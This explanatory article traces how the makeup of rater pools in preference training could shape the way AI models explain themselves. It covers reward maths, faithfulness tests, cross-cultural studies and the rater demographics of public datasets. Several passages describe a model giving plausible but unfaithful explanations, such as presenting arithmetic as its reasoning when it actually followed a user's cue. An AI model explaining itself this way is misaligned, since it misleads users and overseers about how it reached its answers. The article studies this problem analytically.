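# How the people who rate AI answers shape the way AI models explain themselves

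## How ratings turn into a way of explaining

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a vast body of existing writing, then train it further to answer questions usefully. In part of this further training, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. Methods like this are called preference training. The people who mark the answers, and any AI models that stand in for them, make up the rater pool.

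Many of the answers that raters compare contain explanations. A model may give reasons after its answer, or write out a "chain of thought", a series of steps leading up to it. Both are self-explanations, and raters judge them as part of the whole answer. A model may therefore learn to explain itself in whatever way its particular raters liked, and its explanations may misrepresent how it reached its answer. No known study tests every step from the makeup of a rater pool to misleading explanations, but the way models are trained gives good reason to take the possibility seriously.

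Preference training is one of several stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it between training to imitate example answers and a newer kind of training on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics. According to the textbook, preference training mostly shapes the style of language and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Explanation style fits this description, since it covers length, wording, confidence, structure and the sort of reason given. Where no automatic check exists, *JudgmentBench* (2026) lists preference judgements as one of the two dominant training signals, along with rubrics, which are written criteria for scoring an answer.

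### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a shop cuts a price by 20% and later raises it by 20%, and a user asks whether the price is back where it began. It ends up 4% lower. Explanation X uses an example in which 100 falls to 80 and then rises to 96. Explanation Y gives the general rule that the rise applies to a smaller amount than the cut did, so it cannot make up the loss. Both explanations are correct, so a rater who has to pick one records only which kind of explanation they prefer. As Lambert points out, the "chosen" answer in such data is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be right or both wrong.

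*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how developers use the ratings. If several raters judged the same answers, the developer first combines their verdicts. The developer then uses the verdicts to train a reward model, which can score any answer, and finally trains the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model is usually a language model itself, with an added output that turns a question and an answer into a single number. It receives only the text, with no information about the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but isn't given to the reward model, and the rater's identity is one of its main examples.

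The standard bridge from verdicts to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the two explanations have scores $r_X$ and $r_Y$, the probability that a rater picks X is

$$P(X \text{ over } Y) = \frac{e^{r_X}}{e^{r_X} + e^{r_Y}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_X - r_Y)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Training moves the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, so if a share $p$ of raters picks X, the reward gap settles at

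$$r_X - r_Y = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% majority gives about 2.2.

Now suppose the pool contains two groups. Group A picks the worked case, X, 80% of the time, and group B picks it 30% of the time. If 70% of the ratings come from A, the pool picks X in 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of comparisons, and the gap is 0.62 in favour of X. If only 30% come from A, the pool picks X in 45% of comparisons, and the gap is 0.20 against X. Each group's preferences are the same in both cases, so the reward gap changes sign only because the developer hired a different mix of raters.

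Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, sometimes on an eight-point scale, but Lambert reports that developers commonly reduce the mark to a simple choice before training the reward model. A majority's mild preference can then outweigh a minority's pressing need. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather read about something other than a grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, and the poorer students lose far more than the majority gains. Readers who need worked steps to follow an explanation could lose out in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when there are more than two styles, the reward model ranks each by its average chance of beating the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. A style's rank can therefore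 depend on which other styles it was compared with.

The way a developer combines verdicts matters too. Coyne contrasts passing on the percentage of raters on each side with passing on only the winner. If three raters judge every pair and the developer keeps the majority verdict, X wins about 72% of the time instead of 65% in the first pool, and about 43% instead of 45% in the second. Majority voting therefore widens the gap between the pools before training begins.

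Whether that distance is a fault depends on what the raters are for, and Coyne separates three views. If raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, disagreement between A and B is noise. If they supply evidence, the developer wants experts for matters of fact and a representative sample for matters of community taste. If they have some authority to decide how the system behaves, that authority comes from representing the public, and an unrepresentative pool undermines it.

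### From a score to a habit of explaining

The last step adjusts the language model to earn high scores without letting it wander too far from where it started. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β, multiplied by a measure of drift from the starting model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, roughly the average log-ratio between the new and old probabilities of what the model now writes). This problem has an exact solution. The ideal model takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that everything sums to one. For two answers the rescaling cancels, leaving a simple rule for the odds:

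$$\text{final odds of X} = \text{starting odds of X} \times e^{(r_X - r_Y)/\beta} = \text{starting odds of X} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves the second version, which gives the model's behaviour directly from the raters' split. The rule holds for single answers. It extends to whole styles if we assume that all answers in a style earn the same reward, which is a useful simplification.

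A light penalty of β = 0.1 exaggerates the raters' preference by raising their odds to the tenth power. The following shares are for a starting model that uses X and Y equally often.

| Share of ratings from group A | Raters' choices for X | X in outputs, β = 1 | X in outputs, β = 0.5 | X in outputs, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 65% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 45% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 55% | 73% |
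| 35% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 45% | 27% |
| 30% | 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |

At β = 0.1, a 20-point difference between the pools becomes a difference of almost 88 points between the models. The middle rows are perhaps more worrying. A recruiter might not notice a shift from 35% to 45% in a pool's makeup, but here that shift raises the worked case from about a quarter of outputs to almost three quarters.

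Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat this as a bias in the method, separate from any bias in the raters. The model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it only when β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. With no penalty, the model gives only the answer the majority prefers, even if that majority is 51%. They propose a different penalty that rewards variety, under which the ideal model reproduces the raters' split. In a test on Llama-2-7B, a small open model, a version of this penalty cut their measure of mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57. Some of the amplification thus comes from the choice of method, though a good deal of mismatch remained.

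Two shortcuts give similar results. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which substitutes the exact solution into the Bradley–Terry formula. This removes the reward from the formula, so the developer can train the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Best-of-N draws N answers from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score. If style alone decides the score, the starting odds are even and N is 4, X appears in 94% of outputs under the first pool and 6% under the second. A 51% majority would have had the same effect as a 65% one, because only the order of the scores matters.

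### Why real training falls short

No developer reaches the ideal model. The reward model only approximates what raters want, since it is fitted to a limited number of noisy choices, and optimising hard against it brings out its quirks, such as the bias towards length that Lambert mentions. Developers may also stop training early. Xiao and colleagues note that this reduces the amplification but doesn't change where the training was heading.

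The starting model also affects the result. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the rule as a sum in which the final log-odds equal the starting log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. In the first pool the second term is 6.19, enough to overcome starting odds of up to about 488 to 1 against X. Odds that long are common between individual texts. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers at random, the starting model very often put nearly all the probability on one of the two, perhaps because a text's probability shrinks rapidly with its length. Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's corrections fade as the model improves on its starting point, so training can stall while the model still favours the answer that raters rejected. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), when a model lacks the capacity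 to fit every preference at once, the result can also depend on how often each pair was compared.

Chen and colleagues measured the shortfall on four open models of about seven billion parameters. They checked how often each model gave the higher probability to the answer that most raters preferred. The models did so for 40 to 54% of pairs, which was 19 to 59 percentage points below what ideal training would have achieved. These are old models. The test also measured the probability of fixed texts rather than the style a model adopts when it writes freely, so preference training may still affect style despite the low scores. But the scores do mean that 99.8% should not be read as a forecast. The rule gives the direction of the effect and a reason to expect amplification, but the size of the effect in a real model has to be measured.

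### Faithful, plausible and correct

Whether a learned style misleads is a separate question, and answering it requires distinguishing two qualities that people often confuse when they call an explanation "good". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the reasons given with it for the real ones.

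Correctness is a third property, and it applies to the answer. In the earlier example, the user might add that an accountant says the price comes out the same, and the model might agree because of that remark. If it explains that a cut and a rise of 20% cancel out, many readers will find this convincing, but the answer is wrong and the explanation is unfaithful. If it says that it followed the accountant, the explanation is faithful but the answer is still wrong. The accountant might instead have said "4% lower", and the model might have repeated this and added the arithmetic afterwards. The answer and the arithmetic would then be right, but the explanation would misreport where the answer came from. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and to avoid any answer key supplied by people.

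Jacovi and Goldberg would also keep human opinion of the explanation out of tests of faithfulness. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Even if an explanation helps users make better decisions, that is little evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked. Training a component to write explanations from human examples raises a similar problem, since the training aims for plausible explanations and does not guarantee faithful ones. Preference training on explanations seems to raise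 much the same problem.

A faithful explanation can still mislead. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a second 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, examines systems in which one part selects words from a text and another part makes a decision using only those words. The selected words are a faithful record of what the second part received, but the first part may already have made the decision and passed it on through the pattern of its selection. For one such system, a separate program that saw only the positions of the selected words in film reviews guessed the verdict correctly 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. This shows that the positions carried information about the verdict, though not that the system used it. A reader who assumed the highlighted words were the evidence the system had weighed could be badly misled, even if nothing they were told was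 false. Both papers treat faithfulness as more than a yes-or-no question, and the first argues for measuring it by degree.

### The cue test

If opinion cannot measure faithfulness, it has to be measured by experiment. In an older approach called erasure, the experimenter deletes the parts of the input that an explanation names as important and checks whether the decision changes. In the counterfactual cue test, the experimenter starts instead with a part of the prompt that might sway the model, such as the accountant's remark, and runs the question with and without it. A careful experimenter repeats both versions, because answers vary from run to run. If removing the cue changes the answer, the cue had an influence, and the experimenter then checks whether the original explanation mentioned it.

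The acknowledgement rate is the share of explanations that mention a cue when the cue changed the answer. If a cue changes the answers to 50 of 200 questions and the explanations mention it in 10 of those 50, the rate is 20%. The other 150 questions are excluded because an explanation doesn't need to mention a cue that made no difference. Experimenters also have to decide what counts as a mention, since an explanation can repeat a cue, such as an accountant's view, without admitting that the model relied on it.

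In this test, leaving out a cue that changed the answer is good evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but an explanation that mentions the cue may still leave out other influences. The test also can't check whether an explanation omits habits the model acquired in training, because nobody can remove those habits by editing the prompt.

A rater has much less information than the experimenter. The rater sees only the question and the two answers, with no second run in which the accountant's remark is missing. Arithmetic that produced an answer looks identical to arithmetic added for show, so raters give them the same mark. The reward model also receives only text, so it can't tell them apart either. An honest "I followed your accountant" may even look lazy beside a neat calculation. How far raters' approval diverges from faithfulness is an empirical question.

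### Four links

The makeup of a rater pool can make explanations less faithful only if four things are true, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. Groups of people differ in the explanations they prefer. To show this, researchers need people from each group to compare explanations of the same answer. If the answers differ as well, a preference for one explanation may simply be a preference for the better answer.

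2. Their ratings carry the difference. A taste that people report in a survey may vanish under a rater's instructions and time limits. The evidence has to come from ratings of the kind developers train on, with the raters' groups on record, or from two pools who judge the same pairs under the same conditions.

3. Training passes the difference on. The cleanest experiment trains two copies of one model on the same questions and answer pairs, changes only whose ratings count, and compares how the two copies explain themselves on new questions. Outsiders can seldom reconstruct this for a released model: as of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them.

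4. The learned style is less faithful. This takes a cue test on the models from such an experiment, before and after training, with a check on how often the cue swayed each of them. A longer or more confident style is not unfaithful merely because raters liked it.

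## Do people in different cultures want different explanations?

Psychologists have reported for decades that people in different countries explain behaviour in different ways. If they also want different explanations from AI, moving a developer's rating work from one country to another could change how its model explains itself, even if every rater follows the same instructions. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, argue that people in different cultures are likely to want different explanations and that researchers have mostly failed to look for this. They reviewed a decade of user studies, in which researchers show people explanations of AI decisions and ask for their reactions.

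The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of explanation. An internalist explanation accounts for an action by something inside the agent, such as a belief, a desire or a character trait. An externalist explanation accounts for it by social roles, norms or circumstances outside the agent. If a nurse helps a patient in trouble, an internalist explanation might be that she wanted to help, and an externalist one might be that looking after patients is her role.

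Software can offer both kinds of explanation too. In one study that Peters and Carman reviewed, a learning app called Wiski displays the message "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise". In the externalist version they wrote, the exercise matches the level of most Wiski users similar to this one. The externalist example in AIhub's *Understanding AI outputs* (2024), a short account of the same research, explains a flu diagnosis by the patient's symptoms and the diagnostic criteria the classifier learned in training. Neither kind is inherently more faithful. "Wiski thinks" may loosely describe a real calculation, while the message about other users would be false if the app had never compared users.

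The boundary between the two is less clear than the nurse example suggests. Peters and Carman classified as internalist any explanation presented as capturing a model's internal decision parameters, including scores for how much each input mattered. By their rule, a bank system's report that low income counted most against an applicant is internalist, yet many applicants would take it as a statement about their circumstances.

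### What 206 user studies covered

In July 2022 Peters and Carman searched three databases for English-language studies published since January 2012 and found 1,988 distinct papers. They kept 192 after a first screening and found 14 more by following citations. They classified each paper independently and agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.71 to 0.90).

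They wanted to know whether the researchers showed awareness that culture might limit their results, where participants came from, how broadly the researchers stated their conclusions, and whether broader conclusions rested on more varied samples.

On the first question, 193 of the 206 papers (93.7%) showed no such awareness. On the second, 99 papers didn't give the participants' country or region. Of the 107 that did, 87 had only participants from "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries, 11 had mixed samples, and nine had only participants from elsewhere. The United States appeared in 53 papers and the United Kingdom, the next most common country, in 13.

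Of those 107 papers, 75 drew at least one conclusion that seemed to apply to everyone, such as the claim that "humans often fail to trust an AI when they should". Sixty-three of the 75 had tested only WEIRD participants, and 56 had drawn their participants from a single country or region. Peters and Carman found no significant tendency for papers with broader conclusions to have more diverse samples. Of 34 literature reviews of such studies, 28 did not mention cultural variation and 32 did not comment on the Western samples.

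The figure for broad conclusions is perhaps the least informative, because one unqualified sentence was enough to put a paper in that category, however careful the rest of it was. The samples are a more serious problem. Even so, culture may make little difference to explanations, and counting papers cannot settle whether it does. That would take studies that show internalist and externalist explanations to people from different cultures. Only seven of the 206 papers considered explanations that appeal to social rules, contexts or functions, and none compared people's responses to the two kinds in the way Peters and Carman had in mind. They write that "we currently lack the data to tell" whether people from collectivist and individualist cultures would respond differently to their paired examples. They also note that research published in Chinese may have filled some of the gap.

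### The psychology behind the argument

They expect a difference because of older research on how people explain one another's behaviour. They cite Miller's 1984 comparison of India and the United States, along with studies covering Saudi Arabia, Korea, China and Japan. Western participants tended to attribute behaviour to a person's attitudes, beliefs or character. Non-Western participants more often referred to the situation or to social rules, and were less likely to attribute behaviour to an internal state when a situational cause was available. A 2003 study by Choi and colleagues comes closer to testing what people want from an explanation. Its Korean participants preferred more contextual information than the Americans did when explaining behaviour.

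Many cultural psychologists fit these findings into a wider theory about attention, which *Culture and Attention* (Masuda, Batdorj and Senzaki, 2020) summarises. Analytic thinkers concentrate on the main object and tend to set its surroundings aside, while holistic thinkers attend to the object in relation to its context. According to the theory, analytic thinking dominates in Western Europe and North America, and holistic thinking in China, Korea and Japan. In one experiment, Japanese participants who watched animated underwater scenes described the whole scene, while Americans described the features of the main object.

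It is hard to tell from this how large or reliable the differences in explanation are. Peters and Carman's table of the research gives the direction of each finding without sample sizes or effect sizes. They also chose studies for their relevance to AI explanations, so they would have had little reason to include failed replications. Masuda and colleagues are sympathetic to the theory but want more tests of whether its findings replicate, particularly the findings that trace holistic thinking in southern China to rice farming.

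One study in the table shows how much a summary can leave out. In *Influencing Preferences for Different Types of Causal Explanation of Complex Events*, Klein, Rasmussen and colleagues (2014) ran three experiments in which college students assessed single-cause and multiple-cause explanations of two events, the American economic collapse of 2007–08 and the sudden success of the US military in Iraq in 2007. Malaysian students of Chinese ethnicity preferred the complex explanations more than American students did. Peters and Carman report this as a preference for detail among Malaysians and for simplicity among Americans, and in their main text they describe it as a finding about participants from East Asia.

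Klein and colleagues' findings were more conditional. Students preferred a complex explanation to a simple one when they could compare the two. Without that comparison, simple explanations became more popular and the difference between Americans and Malaysians disappeared. Both events being explained were also American, so the two groups may have differed in how much they already knew about them as well as in culture.

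The national difference appeared when the students compared explanations side by side, which is how raters typically judge answers in preference training. It vanished when they saw only one explanation, as someone who asks a model a question usually does. If the result holds for AI explanations, rater pools from two countries could push a model towards different levels of complexity, even though readers in both countries would have been about equally content with either level. The students also preferred simpler explanations for less sophisticated audiences, so a rater judging on behalf of an imagined beginner may choose differently from one judging for themselves, whatever country each comes from.

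The table also shows that participants from East Asia preferred indirect communication, while Western participants preferred direct communication, in settings that included recommendations from robots. Peters and Carman illustrate the contrast with "Drink water" and "Drinking water may alleviate headaches". But the second sentence is also more tentative and includes a reason, so if the pair is typical, people who chose the indirect wording might simply have wanted to know why they should drink.

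Even a large and stable cultural difference in how people explain behaviour wouldn't establish that they want different explanations from AI. Miller's participants explained what people do, while a rater judges a finished explanation of what a machine did. Someone might explain a neighbour's conduct by family duty and still want to know which numbers a loan program had used. Peters and Carman mention that in parts of the Pacific, custom discourages people from speculating in public about what others are thinking. We don't know whether that reticence would make "I am confident that" sound wrong from a chatbot, since the chatbot would be describing its own state. It is a reasonable hypothesis that such cultural differences carry over to what people want from AI, but it needs tests with AI explanations.

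### Tests with AI explanations

Some researchers have measured thinking style directly instead of comparing nationalities. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) asked 468 people in the United Kingdom to rate explanations from an imaginary household robot. The researchers described 28 actions, each with one explanation. If the robot prepared a meal, a belief explanation was that "it was close to a usual mealtime". A goal explanation named what the robot was trying to achieve, a combined explanation gave both, and a baseline explanation only restated the action.

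Beliefs and goals are both internal states, so this does not test internalist against externalist explanations. But the belief in the example is about the time of day, which is outside the robot. Under the theory of attention, one might expect holistic thinkers to like belief explanations best, because these describe the situation. *Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors*, an earlier study by the same three researchers, found instead that holistic thinkers preferred goals and analytic thinkers preferred beliefs. Because there were plausible arguments for either result, Kopecka and colleagues registered the second study without predicting the direction of the association.

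Each participant rated seven explanations of each type for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 7, so each type's total could range from 7 to 49. The first row below gives the median totals. The other rows show how the totals changed with each one-unit rise on either of two measures of holistic thinking, with the other traits in the study held constant.

| | Belief | Goal | Combined | Restated action |
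|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median total | 38 | 36 | 42 | 20 |
| Seeing causes in the situation as well as the actor | 0.280 | −0.046 | 0.641 | −0.841 |
| Attending to the whole scene | −0.086 | 0.212 | −0.119 | 1.085 |

Combined explanations were the favourite, and 64% of participants gave them the highest total or a tie for it. Thinking style mattered much less. Of the eight changes in the lower rows, only the 0.641 was statistically significant. It means that people who see causes in the situation as well as the actor found combined explanations a little more useful.

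Kopecka and colleagues then tried to remove the tendency to rate everything highly by subtracting each person's total for restated actions from their other totals. This produced a second pattern, in which people who attend to the whole scene had lower adjusted scores for belief and combined explanations. The direction fits the earlier study, but the subtraction created most of the effect. The adjusted slope for belief explanations is −0.086 − 1.085 = −1.171, and more than nine tenths of it comes from ratings of the restated actions, which explain nothing. The two measures of holistic thinking also give opposite results for combined explanations after the adjustment (+1.482 and −1.204), so it is hard to say what "holistic thinkers" want. The second study is at best a partial replication of the first.

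The same experiment shows how cross-cultural comparisons can mislead. People with a positive attitude to the robot rated all four types higher, including restatements. If a group rates everything a point higher, the reward gap doesn't change. A difference between countries is therefore evidence for the first link only if it is larger for one kind of explanation than for another.

*The Influence of Content and Explainability*, by Said, Kang and Potinteu, reports one of the few experiments that compare countries. It tested a chatbot built on GPT-4 with 297 people in Germany and South Korea, using quotas to balance the samples. The experiment varied the topic and the amount of contextual information given with the answers, which the Korean participants in 2003 had wanted more of. The South Korean participants trusted the chatbot more than the German participants did, reported better experiences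 with it and were more inclined to see AI as an opportunity. Across the two countries combined, trust was lower on disputed social topics such as migration than on health or entertainment.

Koreans' higher trust overall would cancel out when the same person compares two answers. The interaction between country, topic and explanation condition is more relevant, because it means the effect of the extra context depended on where people lived and what they were reading about. Said and colleagues therefore have some evidence that culture changes how people receive an explanation, but it doesn't support a simple rule such as "Koreans prefer more context", and 297 people is a modest number for estimating how three factors combine. Participants also reported their trust and experience, which may not predict which of two explanations they would have chosen.

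The explanation people prefer can depend on the situation as well as on who they are. Ahn et al. (2025) treat the value people place on an explanation as a product of the person, the context and the explanation itself, using the example of a man whose loan application was turned down by an AI-based screening process. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) reports an experiment in which people chose between explanations, as raters do in preference training. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the result to change, were unpopular unless they followed a bad outcome, such as a refused loan. Preferences for specific over abstract explanations also varied with how deliberately people think.

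Bad outcomes make counterfactuals more appealing, which can skew comparisons between cultures. If Indian raters mostly judged answers about rejected applications and American raters mostly judged answers about film recommendations, the Indian raters would appear to like counterfactuals more even if the two groups had identical tastes.

Newer work comes closer to the question but doesn't answer it. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,400 people in six countries that varied how humanlike a chatbot's style was. The most humanlike version seemed significantly more human to people in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but the effect was not significant in Egypt, India and Japan. This is weaker evidence of a split than it may appear, because an effect can be significant in one country and not in another even when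 its size is nearly the same in both. The experiment concerns how a chatbot talks in general, but internalist explanations often borrow human vocabulary ("thinks", "knows", "is confident"), so a similar split might turn up in how people read them. In June 2026, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) still described direct cross-cultural studies of what people want from AI as scarce.

### How much a country reveals

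Almost all of this research uses country as a stand-in for culture, and Peters and Carman list that among the limits of their own review. Recent survey answers only partly fit the usual division between individualist, Western countries and collectivist, non-Western ones. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, used World Values Survey questions about authority, obedience, divorce, gender roles and religion to score ten countries from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Nigeria scored 1.94, India 2.08 and China 2.55, much as that division would predict. The United States scored 3.52, but Japan, which psychologists have long used as a standard example of an interdependent, holistic culture, scored highest, at 4.07.

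Japan's score reflects a high acceptance of divorce and low religiosity, which may have little to do with how people explain things. The scores also call for some caution because the paper gives the same figure, 2.08, for India's overall score and its score on a single question about women's careers. But if individualism in a survey is different from individualism in an experiment on explanation, then the label "individualist" is also of little use to a developer trying to predict which explanations a country's people will choose.

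The audit mainly covered the advice that three AI models gave on personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. On average across all responses, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers from the same countries. For Japanese users, it was 0.43 points more collectivist. Jeripity Venkata suspects that the models had learned an old stereotype of Japan from their training text. A researcher who sorts raters into individualists and collectivists by nationality could also be relying on old stereotypes.

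Germany (3.38) and South Korea (3.33) have almost the same individualism score, so individualism as measured here is unlikely to explain why Korean participants trusted the chatbot more. The results of the six-country experiment don't follow the scores either. Japan grouped with India, which scores about two points lower, while Brazil (2.98) grouped with the United States and Germany.

People also differ within the West and within single countries. Masuda and colleagues describe research in which British and German participants fell between Americans and Japanese in how much attention they paid to context. They also describe a study of three small communities in Turkey's Black Sea region that were ethnically similar and shared a language. Herders, who often work alone, tended to think more analytically, while farmers and fishers, who depend on cooperation, tended to think more holistically.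 If work can make neighbours think differently, raters recruited online in Lagos or Manila may resemble online workers elsewhere more than they resemble most of their compatriots. Research cited in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* similarly found that attitudes to AI in general were strongly associated with gender, age and education, while national culture played a secondary role.

The first link is plausible for culture, but there is little evidence for it. Psychologists have found cultural differences in how people explain behaviour, and there are hints that context and complexity appeal to some groups more than others. The research lacks a study in which people from several cultures choose between two explanations of the same AI answer, matched for length and information. Peters and Carman's pairs would need some rewriting for this, because the externalist Wiski message adds a fact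 about other users, and a student of any culture might prefer it for that reason alone.

To decide whom to compare, they also suggest recording each participant's nationality, ethnic background, country of residence, home language and answers to a few questions on individualism, then checking which of these best predicts the responses. A developer could use the result to choose raters. If home language predicted choices better than nationality, for instance, a pool of raters balanced by nationality could still lean heavily towards one style of explanation.

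## What different rater pools reward in public feedback datasets

A group's taste in explanations can affect training only if it shows up in the group's ratings, which is the second link. Several developers and universities have published the ratings they collected, so outsiders can check what raters chose. Raters in different datasets favour different styles of answer, but the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and answers, which may explain some of the most striking contrasts.

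### Who supplied the ratings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes in unusual detail the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. It chose them partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers about which answers were better, with a cut-off of roughly 75%. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, about three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Because of the screening, the contractors' ratings probably resembled the researchers' more closely than those of other young graduates in Manila or Dhaka would have. OpenAI also told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training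 data, then reversed that order for the final evaluations, so the same person could have rated the same explanation higher in one task than in the other.

Surveys of this kind count each rater once, but a reward model is trained on ratings, and a few people may supply most of them. For WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, 56 contractors provided the data, and the five busiest supplied about half of it. *WebGPT* (2021) also reports that two contractors agreed on only 73% of comparisons. OpenAI's pools also changed from project to project, and the raters for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be White and American.

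Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset contains about 160,000 comparisons. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' public documents, describes the raters as entirely US-based and 68% White. Most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where Anthropic picked the most prolific workers and did not screen them for agreement. Anthropic largely let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, but for the harmlessness data it asked them to provoke the model into harmful replies and choose the more harmful of two replies.

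For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a more varied pool of 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. The sample still leaned White, Western and educated. Participants asked their own questions, often about their values or controversial subjects, and scored the answers on a slider without guidelines on what made an answer good. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the rater.

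LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two models and vote for one. Nobody recruits the visitors or tells them what to value, so the pool consists of people who like comparing chatbots enough to do it without pay.

Developers have published much less about their newer pools. Chalkidis found no further information about OpenAI's raters from GPT-4 onwards, and Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention only "several data work platforms". Data companies now also pay doctors, lawyers and other specialists to judge answers in their own fields, but the documents Chalkidis surveyed don't show how much of the rating they do. Chalkidis also reports that developers increasingly rely on AI feedback, in which a model judges or rewrites answers according to written principles.

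### Extracting preferences from a dataset

A reward model can predict which answer raters will choose, but it doesn't show why. Researchers have usually guessed at a feature, such as length or politeness, and tested whether raters liked it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that finds such features automatically.

It first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from a set of 32 features, using about four for each pair. A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second does.

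The features start out as unlabelled numbers. To name one, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which its value is high and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these marks correlate with the feature's values. They have not used the ratings yet, so the list of features shows which differences the raters had a chance to judge.

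The last step estimates which features the raters rewarded. For each feature $j$, Movva and colleagues fit

$$P(\text{first answer chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns any number into a probability. A positive $\beta_j$ means that raters tended to choose the answer with more of the feature. Including $\ell$ prevents a liking for long answers from passing as a liking for, say, headings. Movva and colleagues convert each $\beta_j$ into a change in win rate, the share of comparisons an answer wins.

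On average across the datasets, predicting raters' choices from the features improved on chance by 67% as much as a trained reward model did. The figure was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so the features miss most of what HH-RLHF's raters responded to. In one dataset that included raters' written reasons, 60% of the reasons matched at least one feature active in that pair of answers, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

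The descriptions are still approximate. On Reddit, "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises the win rate by 29 points, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10. The two features must differ in some way that their descriptions leave out. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their results mostly concern advice and opinion and may not apply to worked solutions.

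### What raters rewarded in seven datasets

The study covers four datasets besides HH-RLHF, PRISM and LMArena. In Community Alignment, raters compared four answers that one model wrote to express different values. The other three are votes on Reddit comments, the safety-focused PKU-SafeRLHF, and the data mixture used to train Tulu 3, an open model. The table shows some of the larger effects of style, tone and structure on win rate, in percentage points. Each feature contrasts two options, so a 14-point gain for refusing is the same result as a 14-point loss for complying.

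| Dataset | Favoured | Disfavoured |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Cautious, noncommittal framing (−21); refusals (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | Refusing violent or illegal requests (+14); direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14) |
| PRISM | Informative answers of several sentences (+44); neutral, formal tone (+9) | Definite opinions instead of neutrality (−8); declining to give an opinion (−14) |
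| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief replies without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Refusing harmful requests (+34) | Brief replies without explanation (−28) |
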